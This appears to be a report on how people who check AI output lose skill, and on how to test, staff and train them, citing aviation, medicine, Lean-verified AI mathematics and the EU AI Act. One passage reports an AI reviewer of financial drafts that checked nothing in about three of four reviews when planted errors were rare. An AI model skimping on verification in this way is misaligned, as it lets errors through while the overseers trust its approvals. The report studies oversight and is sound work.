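Nuclear rules also give senior operators credit for practice when they direct someone else at the controls, a provision that is riskier to copy. The software equivalent would count directing an AI agent as practice in programming. That might be reasonable for an engineer who follows each step closely, but the 747 pilots had supervised a navigation computer for years and still struggled without it.

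Practice is also harder to count in an office. A landing is a clear unit of work, but a code change can be one line or 400, so an engineer could meet a quota of changes with trivial edits. A quota of hours would be no better if it included time spent approving AI code with little thought. A useful minimum would have to specify the kind of work, such as diagnosing a fault without help, and the employer would have to record it. The FAA's experience with its 2013 alert suggests that encouragement alone isn't enough.

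## What the cases share and how far calculators resemble AI

### The cases compared

In this table, "practice" means doing the work without the tool, by hand or in the head. The last column rates how well each study's design can show what caused the result, so a study that covered only an hour can still be rated strong.

| Who was studied | Had the skill already? | Did practice continue? | What was tested without the tool | Result | Strength of design |
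|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in Ellington's calculator studies | Partly | Yes | Written arithmetic | About as good as pupils without calculators | Moderate: many comparisons, often short |
| Pupils from former CAN schools | No | Yes, mostly in the head | Not tested separately | Similar scores, more mental methods | Weak: schools not randomly assigned |
| 482 undergraduates with rigged or working calculators | Probably, for easy problems | Unknown | General numeracy | Most missed small errors, many missed large ones | Strong on noticing, but can't show whether calculators weakened the skill |
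| 19 Polish doctors | Yes | Yes, in nearly half of colonoscopies | Finding adenomas | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of patients | Weak: different patients before and after |
| 13 Norwegian doctors | Six were experienced | Not in the AI phase | Finding polyps of 5 mm or more | No clear change | Weak to moderate: few doctors |
| 53 Japanese doctors | To varying degrees | Yes, in half of the rooms | Finding adenomas | No decline over three years | Moderate: one centre |
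| 52 programmers new to Trio | Knew Python, not Trio | Only if they chose to | Debugging, code reading, concepts | 4.15 points lower out of 27 | Strong, but small and within an hour |
| Nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils | Partly | Less with the plain chatbot | Mathematics exam | 5.4 points lower out of 100 with the plain chatbot, no clear change with the tutor | Strong, but tested the same day |
| 211 undergraduates writing essays | No | Most used AI to understand the topic | Knowledge of the topic | 7.2 points higher, and 3.9 after a week | Strong, but only a week |
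| 585 adults solving fractions | Yes | Not for about ten minutes | Three more fraction problems | Solved 71%, against 77% | Strong, but within minutes |
| 16 Boeing 747 pilots | Yes | Some hand-flying, no beacon navigation | Both skills | Hand control mostly held, navigation was poor | Weak: no earlier scores or comparison group |
| 66 Boeing 737 pilots | Yes | Varied | A hand-flown approach | Steadier speed with more recent practice | Weak: correlation only |
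| Reactor operators | Yes | Yes, by regulation | Operating test every year | No comparison available | None |

People mostly kept a skill, or went on learning it, when they still used it themselves, and tended to do worse when the tool did that part for them. The most useful comparisons are within single studies. The 747 pilots could still control the plane by hand, as they do in takeoffs and landings, but struggled with beacon navigation, which none of them still practised. The Turkish pupils did worse after practising with a chatbot that gave answers, but not after using one that gave hints.

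Several cases don't fit. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas although they kept working without AI, probably in part because their patients changed. The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after a period with AI, perhaps because a doctor using it still has to look at the bowel. Almost all of the undergraduates with rigged calculators could subtract 1942 from 1994, so more practice at subtraction would probably not have made them question the display.

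The essay-writing students fit the pattern only if asking a chatbot for explanations counts as practice. That makes the argument partly circular, because any activity could be called practice once it turned out to help. To avoid this, researchers have to decide beforehand which activity exercises the skill and then assign people to it at random, which the experiment with two chatbots in Turkey came close to doing.

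No study in the table tested how well skilled adults judge someone else's work after a year without practice.

### How much weight the calculator research can bear

Margondai and colleagues treat the calculator meta-analyses as substantial evidence against the idea that tools generally erode skill. They also cite a pooled analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But they leave open whether generative AI will follow the same pattern. They write that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over composing thoughts. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

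The calculator results are reassuring only about people who keep practising, as most of those pupils did. Margondai and colleagues overstate the results when they write that calculators improved pupils' skills. Pupils who had used calculators did better on tests that allowed them, but with pencil and paper they computed about as well as pupils who had not.

The research on older adults is even less relevant. People in good cognitive health may be more likely to take up new technology, and people without dementia can still lose a specific skill such as long division. A study of satellite navigation that Margondai and colleagues also cite is more relevant, because a driver who follows spoken directions largely stops navigating. Habitual users had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years. This is also a correlation, and people who are already losing their sense of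 direction may use satellite navigation more.

Voinea and colleagues accept that calculators did little general harm but doubt that the same is true of language models. They divide tool use into three stages: a person supplies the input, the tool transforms it, and the person interprets the output. Someone splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to add and what to divide by, whereas a language model can make those decisions too.

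They also cite four meta-analyses from 2025 in which students who used language models tended to learn more, but note that most of the experiments were short and had no follow-up. One of the four has probably been withdrawn since. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports the retraction of a May 2025 paper that matches it in journal, year and findings.

### Fluency, scope and the cost of checking

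Voinea and colleagues argue that language models differ from calculators in three ways. One is that a language model's polished text looks finished, so people are inclined to accept it, whereas they still have to interpret a calculator's number.

People defer to bare numbers too, though. Most of the students with rigged calculators accepted the inflated cost per credit hour, even though no explanation came with it. People also make mistakes when the interpretation is left to them, like the pupils who got 7.452380952 coaches. Fluent text may still make deference more common. Researchers could test this by showing people the same wrong answers with and without a polished explanation, but none of the experiments in the table did so. The explanation might even help people catch errors, because it gives a careful reader more places to find the mistake.

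The cases give better evidence that it matters how much of the task a tool takes over. In the experiment with student-built web games, the researchers varied how much of the code the AI wrote, and students understood their code less well when the AI wrote more of it.

But a calculator also removes practice in the one thing it does, as the letter arithmetic experiment showed. Language models can do more things, so they seem to put more skills at risk in the same way. How many depends partly on how people use them. The students in the essay-writing study had a chatbot that could have done everything, but few used it that way.

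The last difference is that a language model's answers take more work to check. A calculator gives the right answer if the person enters the right problem, but a language model can give a misleading answer to a well-posed question. The effort of checking can't fully explain why people miss errors, since many students accepted −63 as the answer to −9 × −7, which takes a second to check. But it does matter for the payroll engineer, who has 400 lines to read.

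AI has also become much more reliable since GPT-4 got half of the Turkish pupils' problems wrong, which makes it more like a calculator. Even when mistakes are rare, finding one in a long piece of work can still take a lot of effort. In mathematics, a machine can now do much of that checking too.

### Proof checkers and AI mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on.

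Three of 722 papers is 0.4 percent, but this can't be treated as an error rate because nobody had yet checked all the others. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 14 more papers had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI had anticipated corrections, and its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions a protocol for revising the papers.

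None of the withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A mathematician or an AI writes a statement and its proof as code. The proof compiles only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a proof that depended on a wrong sign would not compile.

About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent had a complete Lean proof.

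When a complete proof compiles, people don't need the skill of following it line by line to know that the formal statement is true, much as people with a calculator don't need long division to get the answer. Someone still has to check that the code contains no extra axioms and no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof.

Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

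### Whether the statement says what was meant

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, because Lean can't check whether it matches the theorem the writer intended.

People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, a case that Fermat settled himself, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The payroll program that counts overtime by the fortnight has the same fault, because its code is valid but calculates the wrong thing.

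Some of OpenAI's papers show why people have to check what the Lean code states. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who trusted one of these papers because it came with Lean code, without reading the code, would be relying on a check that nobody had made.

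A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with the original easily, but some statements are very long. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups using about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

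A compiled proof also doesn't show that the written argument is sound. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, so someone who saw only that it compiled could easily conclude that the original was right. Setting x to 0 would have exposed the mistake, since the expression equals 1 and the faulty factors give −1.

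Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For one estimate, the paper assumes control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version assumes five and so proves something weaker. The researchers don't claim the paper's argument is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger estimate can't rely on the Lean code and still has to follow the written steps.

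AI can also help with this kind of comparison. When asked about the same estimate, GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in less than four minutes, although the researchers had already told it which lemma they suspected.

The Navier–Stokes proof also raises the question of whether OpenAI solved the right problem. OpenAI proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof uses a contrived external force. The official 2000 wording of the million-dollar prize problem allows such a force, but most experts wanted to know what happens without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Their objection concerns what mathematicians wanted to learn, which a proof checker can't assess.

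In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support translating mathematics into formal code but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, later proofs could build on AI-written definitions that nobody has compared with the originals.

### When the human answer key is wrong

Researchers usually measure how often an AI is right by comparing its answers with a key written by people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

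The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they rechecked them with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the AI's answer matched the corrected solution. The AI had not reported the errors, but its answers led the experts to find them.

An answer key becomes less useful as the AI approaches the accuracy of the people who wrote the key. Suppose a key is wrong on 5 of 100 problems, and never on a problem the AI also gets wrong. If the AI gets 20 wrong, the two disagree on 25 problems, and the key is right on 20 of them. If the AI gets only 2 wrong, they disagree on 7, and a person who marks every disagreement as the AI's mistake will be wrong on 5 of those.

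Agreement is better evidence in this test because the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same one. But the answer key and the AI's answers were not always independent. Chandra and colleagues say that some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. If the expert's AI and the tested one made the same mistake, the answers would match and nobody would have a reason to recheck them.

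Seeded errors avoid part of this difficulty, but the false-alarm rate is accurate only if the rest of the work has no errors. If a reviewer flags a real mistake that nobody planted, the manager will count it as a false alarm, which could make the best reviewers look the most careless.

The physicists settled their disagreements with the AI by re-examining their own solutions, which they could do because they knew how to solve the problems. Supervisors have often given new graduate students problems like these to teach them the techniques. Chandra and colleagues now consider such problems unsuitable as first research projects unless everyone understands that the aim is to work through the problem, not to get the result.

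## Staffing and training a team that checks AI work

Nobody has followed teams of AI reviewers for several years to find out which staffing plan keeps them competent, so managers have to rely on short experiments and on practices that airlines, power plants and airports adopted for other jobs. The table lists the staffing and training decisions in order and shows what supports each one.

| Step | Rests mainly on | Details |
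|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the errors that reviewers must catch | Evidence | AI checkers miss some types of error far more often than others |
| 2. Test staff without the AI | Evidence | In several experiments, good results with a tool hid weaker unaided performance |
| 3. Set a practice floor | Analogy | Pilots and reactor operators have one, but no study has tested the minimums |
| 4. Assign the work | Evidence for unaided first judgements, analogy for rotation | People who see an AI's wrong answer often adopt it |
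| 5. Train juniors | Evidence, from short experiments | Learners did better when they did part of the work themselves |
| 6. Retest | Evidence that skills fade, analogy for how fast | Most of the data come from other kinds of task |

### Name the errors that reviewers must catch

A manager can test reviewers only on specific kinds of error, so the payroll company could list those that would hurt it most, such as a wrong overtime threshold, an out-of-date pay rate or an edit that nobody asked for. For each kind, Gan and Gan advise deciding when reviewers must catch the error and what information they would still have if their automated checker failed.

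Omissions also belong on the list, though they are easy to forget because there is no wrong line to point at. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A payroll program that never handles staff who leave mid-month has the same kind of fault, which a reviewer can notice only if she already knows what the program should do.

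Detection rates also vary among errors that appear in the text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught 41 percent of the errors overall, including about half of the numerical and mathematical errors but only 9 percent of the citation errors. Most systems also caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. To find weaknesses that an overall rate would hide, a manager can plant errors of several types and degrees of subtlety and score each type separately. Human reviewers of code may have different weaknesses from AI reviewers of papers, so the company has to test its own reviewers.

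### Test staff without the AI

The measure of skill from signal detection theory is called d-prime, written d′:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is a rate's position on the normal curve, which is 0 for 50 percent, 1.282 for 90 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. A team that detects 50 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent has a d′ of 0 + 1.645, or 1.645. To detect 90 percent at the same false-alarm rate, it would need a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

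A small test measures a reviewer's skill only very roughly. The reviewer in the opening example flagged 15 of 20 faulty changes and 4 of 80 sound ones, so her d′ is about 2.32. The standard error is about 0.39, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.1. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, she could be detecting anywhere from less than half of all errors to more than nine-tenths.

Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items would measure a d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90 percent. Raising the number of sound items to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. The extra sound items help because a careful reviewer wrongly flags only about 5 in 100, which is too few to estimate that rate precisely.

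At 15 minutes each, 200 items would take one reviewer 50 hours. Spreading the test over months of ordinary work is more practical, and airports already do this. Real weapons are so rare that airport screeners become less inclined to flag anything, and they get little feedback on how well they search. Many airports therefore add stored X-ray images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that screeners get feedback on these images. At many airports, screeners whose detection rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

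The planted items have to look real, because a screener who learns to spot fakes could score well and still miss a real gun. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted items from a European airport, where the average detection rate was 88 percent. They rated 34 percent of the images as unrealistic in some way. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

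Reviewers would also recognise a planted bug if it were written in a style that the agent never uses. Real mistakes from the agent's past work would be harder to recognise as plants when put back into new code. Someone also has to check that every planted bug is removed before the code goes into use.

Airports use the detection rate to identify weak screeners. A software company should also count false alarms, meaning how often reviewers flag work that someone has independently verified as sound.

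### Why a better checker can leave less human skill

Gan and Gan use a model to explain why an organisation whose staff pass the tests today might still let their skill decline, even if its managers foresee the decline and bear the consequences of every undetected error. All of the model's figures are simulated.

The model treats checking as adding up evidence from separate sources, each measured by its d′ squared:

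d′² = 0.25 + human skill + automated checker

The 0.25 represents people's ability to detect errors without special training. Because the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5 percent, their total ability determines the detection rate. Human skill shrinks by 15 percent per period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The checker is out of action 20 percent of the time, and each failure lasts about eight periods on average. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors.

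An extra unit of human skill improves detection less when the checker is good. For a team with a skill of 2.46 in these units, one more unit raises detection from about 72 to 79 percent alongside a weak checker (2.25), but only from 99.6 to 99.7 percent alongside a strong one (16). The extra unit would add 11 percentage points while the checker was down, but the checker is down only a fifth of the time. With the strong checker, most practice therefore costs more than it saves, and the organisation cuts it.

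The table shows the outcome for three organisations whose checkers have worked without a break for a long time.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's evidence (d′²) | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Human skill kept (d′²) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
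| Detection five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Over the long run, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker. But when their checkers are down, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an error can do before the checker is working again.

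Real organisations may keep less skill than the model predicts, because they don't always bear the full harm of their mistakes. In the simulation, an organisation that uses the medium checker and bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, it detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If one software update both disabled the checker and introduced new bugs, staff at an organisation that relied on this calculation would have too little skill when they most needed it.

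### Set a practice floor

An organisation can avoid this by setting a minimum skill level that doesn't depend on how often it expects the checker to fail. For example, it could require staff to be able to detect at least 50 percent of errors unaided. In the simulation, this rule doesn't raise costs with the weak and medium checkers, because organisations using them already maintain that much skill. With the strong checker, it raises the combined cost of upkeep and errors by about 15 percent.

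Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and supervision for people who return after falling below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how well people detect errors rather than on hours, but nobody knows how much unaided review keeps a programmer at a given d′. A company has to start with a guess, such as doing a tenth of all reviews unaided, and adjust it based on the test results.

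The floor also has to allow for skill that fades before help arrives. Suppose a team needs 1 unit of skill, loses 10 percent per period and can't get newly trained people until four periods after the checker fails. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it has 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the next three periods. To have 1 unit left in the last of them, it must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The difference is large for a target of 90 percent detection, which requires a d′² of 8.56, of which 8.31 must come from training. Multiplying 8.31 by 1.372 gives 11.4, which corresponds to detecting about 96 percent of errors on the day the checker fails. The 10 percent loss rate is only an illustration. A team would need less in reserve if trainees were already due to qualify, or if checking by hand during the failure kept up its skill.

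### What unaided review costs

Suppose the company's agents produce 4,800 outputs a week, and a reviewer with AI help spends five minutes on each. That takes 400 hours, or ten people reviewing for 40 hours each. Now suppose the staff review a tenth of the outputs, 480 a week, without AI help. At 15 minutes each, these take 120 hours instead of 40. The company needs two more people to cover the extra 80 hours, an increase of 20 percent.

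The number of extra people depends heavily on how long unaided review takes. At 30 minutes per output, the company would need five more people instead of two. Few people can review for 40 hours a week. If each person reviews for 30 hours a week, the team grows from 14 people to 16.

Some of the time spent on unaided reviews can also serve as the test. On a team of 12, each person does 40 unaided reviews a week. If four of those reviews contain a seeded error, each person sees 100 seeded errors in 25 weeks. To measure false alarms, the company also needs enough outputs that it has verified as correct, but it can give the same ones to several reviewers.

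### Assign the work

In an unaided review, the reviewer should record a judgement before seeing what the AI concluded. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI was unsure, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them clearly more accurate when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the problem, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this imbalance.

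Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none. Among those who saw the suggestion without an explanation, the tutors got 66 percent of these questions wrong and the online recruits 76 percent.

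Recording a reviewer's first judgement also lets the manager measure deference to the AI. If she flags a seeded error and then withdraws the flag after seeing the AI's approval, she had the skill to catch the error but deferred. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The manager therefore needs cases in which they disagree.

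Recording a judgement won't help if people abandon it as easily as the good estimators did in 1980. One remedy is to send each disagreement to a second reviewer who has seen neither verdict, though this is untested here.

Reviewers also need to show that they can judge when to overrule the AI, because permission to do so is not enough. The World Economic Forum article argues that the rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 percent and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent. Overriding therefore introduced an error about twice as often as it fixed one. This ratio partly reflects how often the AI was right, since a more accurate AI gives people more correct advice to reject. But more detailed displays changed only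 how often people followed the advice, not how well they told good advice from bad.

Reviewers should also check some work that no automated checker has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checking in the American food-assistance programme. If the AI flags 60 percent of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the target when staff review only flagged cases, and 25 reach it when staff also do ordinary reviews. If the AI flags all the errors it can detect, the figures are 21 and 27. A gap remains because the AI can't detect some types of error. The counts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but reviewing only flagged work will miss errors whenever the checker has blind spots.

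Unaided review may not be enough practice if checking skill depends on having recently written code. The company could rotate all reviewers through writing code by hand or keep a few people doing it permanently. If each reviewer spends one week in six writing code by hand, a team that needs 12 full-time reviewers has to employ 14 or 15 people. The useful code they produce in those weeks offsets part of the extra cost.

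For a small team, rotating reviewers through hands-on work seems safer than keeping a permanent hands-on group. Members of a permanent group would each get more practice, but the company would lose much of its reserve of hands-on skill if two of them resigned, and the other reviewers would get no hands-on practice. The argument for rotation relies on an analogy with pilots, who kept the skills they still used. No study has compared the two arrangements for people who check AI work.

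### When delay or a second checker is better

Waiting is sometimes better protection against a failed checker than extra human skill. If a change isn't urgent, the payroll company can leave it unmerged until the checker is back. The two extra reviewers work about 4,160 hours a year, which is hard to justify solely to cover a two-day failure. But waiting doesn't help with an urgent security fix, or when the checker has stopped finding errors and nobody has noticed.

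Reviewers can also catch more errors during a failure by flagging outputs more readily. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the team with the medium checker detects 50.0 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and 78.9 percent at a rate of 20 percent. If 2 percent of the 4,800 weekly outputs are faulty, that change raises the number of false alarms from about 235 a week to 941. At 15 minutes each, the extra false alarms take 176 hours a week, the work of more than four people. A team may tolerate that for a few days but not for months.

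A second automated checker can replace a lot of human skill if it makes different mistakes from the first. Under the model's assumptions, a backup that detects 78 percent of errors by itself, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would raise the same team from 50 to 90 percent. Training alone would have to more than triple the team's skill to achieve the same result.

Litvak found that the best AI checker caught 71 of the 100 errors and all the checkers together caught 93, which suggests that combining checkers can help because they catch different errors. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when a company combines several checkers. Also, two checkers that consult the same mistaken reference document will make the same mistake.

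The company must also tell an AI checker how thoroughly to work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewed financial drafts that had either no error or one planted wrong figure. When the error rate was 2 percent, the AI checked nothing in about three in four reviews. It seemed to weigh the cost of checking against the chance of an error, both of which were in its instructions. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so a rule to check every figure would have worked here.

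Improving the team's skills is the better investment for catching errors that every automated checker tends to miss, such as omissions, and for work that can't wait.

### Train juniors

The experiments with programmers and students suggest that juniors need to do some of the work themselves before they review an agent's code. A company could have them write small features by hand, then find deliberately planted faults without AI, and then review real changes alongside a senior colleague. They would review alone once they met, without AI, the same target as everyone else. Each part of this plan has some support, but nobody has tested the sequence.

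Exercises could replace some of the routine work that juniors used to learn from. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis of medical training by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. But exercises may not cover all the cases that come up in real work, so juniors still need to do some real work too.

The number of trainees a company needs depends on how many reviewers leave and how long training takes. If two of the 12 reviewers leave each year and a newcomer takes a year to reach the standard, the company needs about two people in training at all times. That year is the four-period delay in the reserve calculation, where each period is three months. Hiring experienced reviewers would be quicker, but they may become scarce if other companies also stop training juniors.

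### Retest people and the checker

No research has established how often to retest code reviewers. Reactor operators take an operating test every year, but errors planted in the payroll team's ordinary work could provide a usable score every six months.

Small losses of skill are hard to detect. In the simulation, the team with the medium checker would lose 0.37 units of skill in one period without practice or training. A test of one person on 100 faulty and 100 sound items measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, which is too large to detect that loss. If ten people each took this test before and after the break, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.36, still too large. After three periods without practice, the loss would be about 0.95, and the same tests would probably show it.

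The manager also has to record how much unaided work people did. Without that record, the manager can't tell whether scores fell because the required minimum of unaided practice was too low or because people didn't meet it. Regression to the mean can also look like skill loss, as it may have at some of the Polish colonoscopy centres. Gan and Gan propose scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to correct for luck in the other.

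The checker also needs regular tests on fresh cases from current work. If its d′ falls, the work has probably changed in a way the checker can't handle. An outage report wouldn't show this, because the checker still appears to be running.

The manager can then compare the scores of people alone, the checker alone, and the two together to see whether people use the checker well. In the model, the d′² of people who use the checker equals their unaided d′² plus the checker's own. For the medium checker, that is 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96, which corresponds to 91 percent detection. If the team detects only 84 percent, its d′² is about 7. The missing 2 units could be due to deference, to people and checker missing the same errors, or, if the checker reports only pass or fail, to the information lost that way. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items per test, chance could easily produce a shortfall this large,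 so the manager should pool results before concluding that anyone is deferring.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which are those put to certain uses listed in Annex III and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that writes payroll code probably isn't high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely.

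The article also requires that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Gan and Gan, found that neither training nor instructions had prevented the bias, even in experts.

Article 26 covers deployers, the act's term for organisations that use these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the act defines it.

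Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

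The act requires competent overseers but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how to keep them competent once AI does the routine work. It sets no minimum amount of practice and requires no test of how well overseers work without AI. Technical standards could fill in such details, but only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. That standard covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

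The same 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has its most specific staffing rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider the rule disproportionate.
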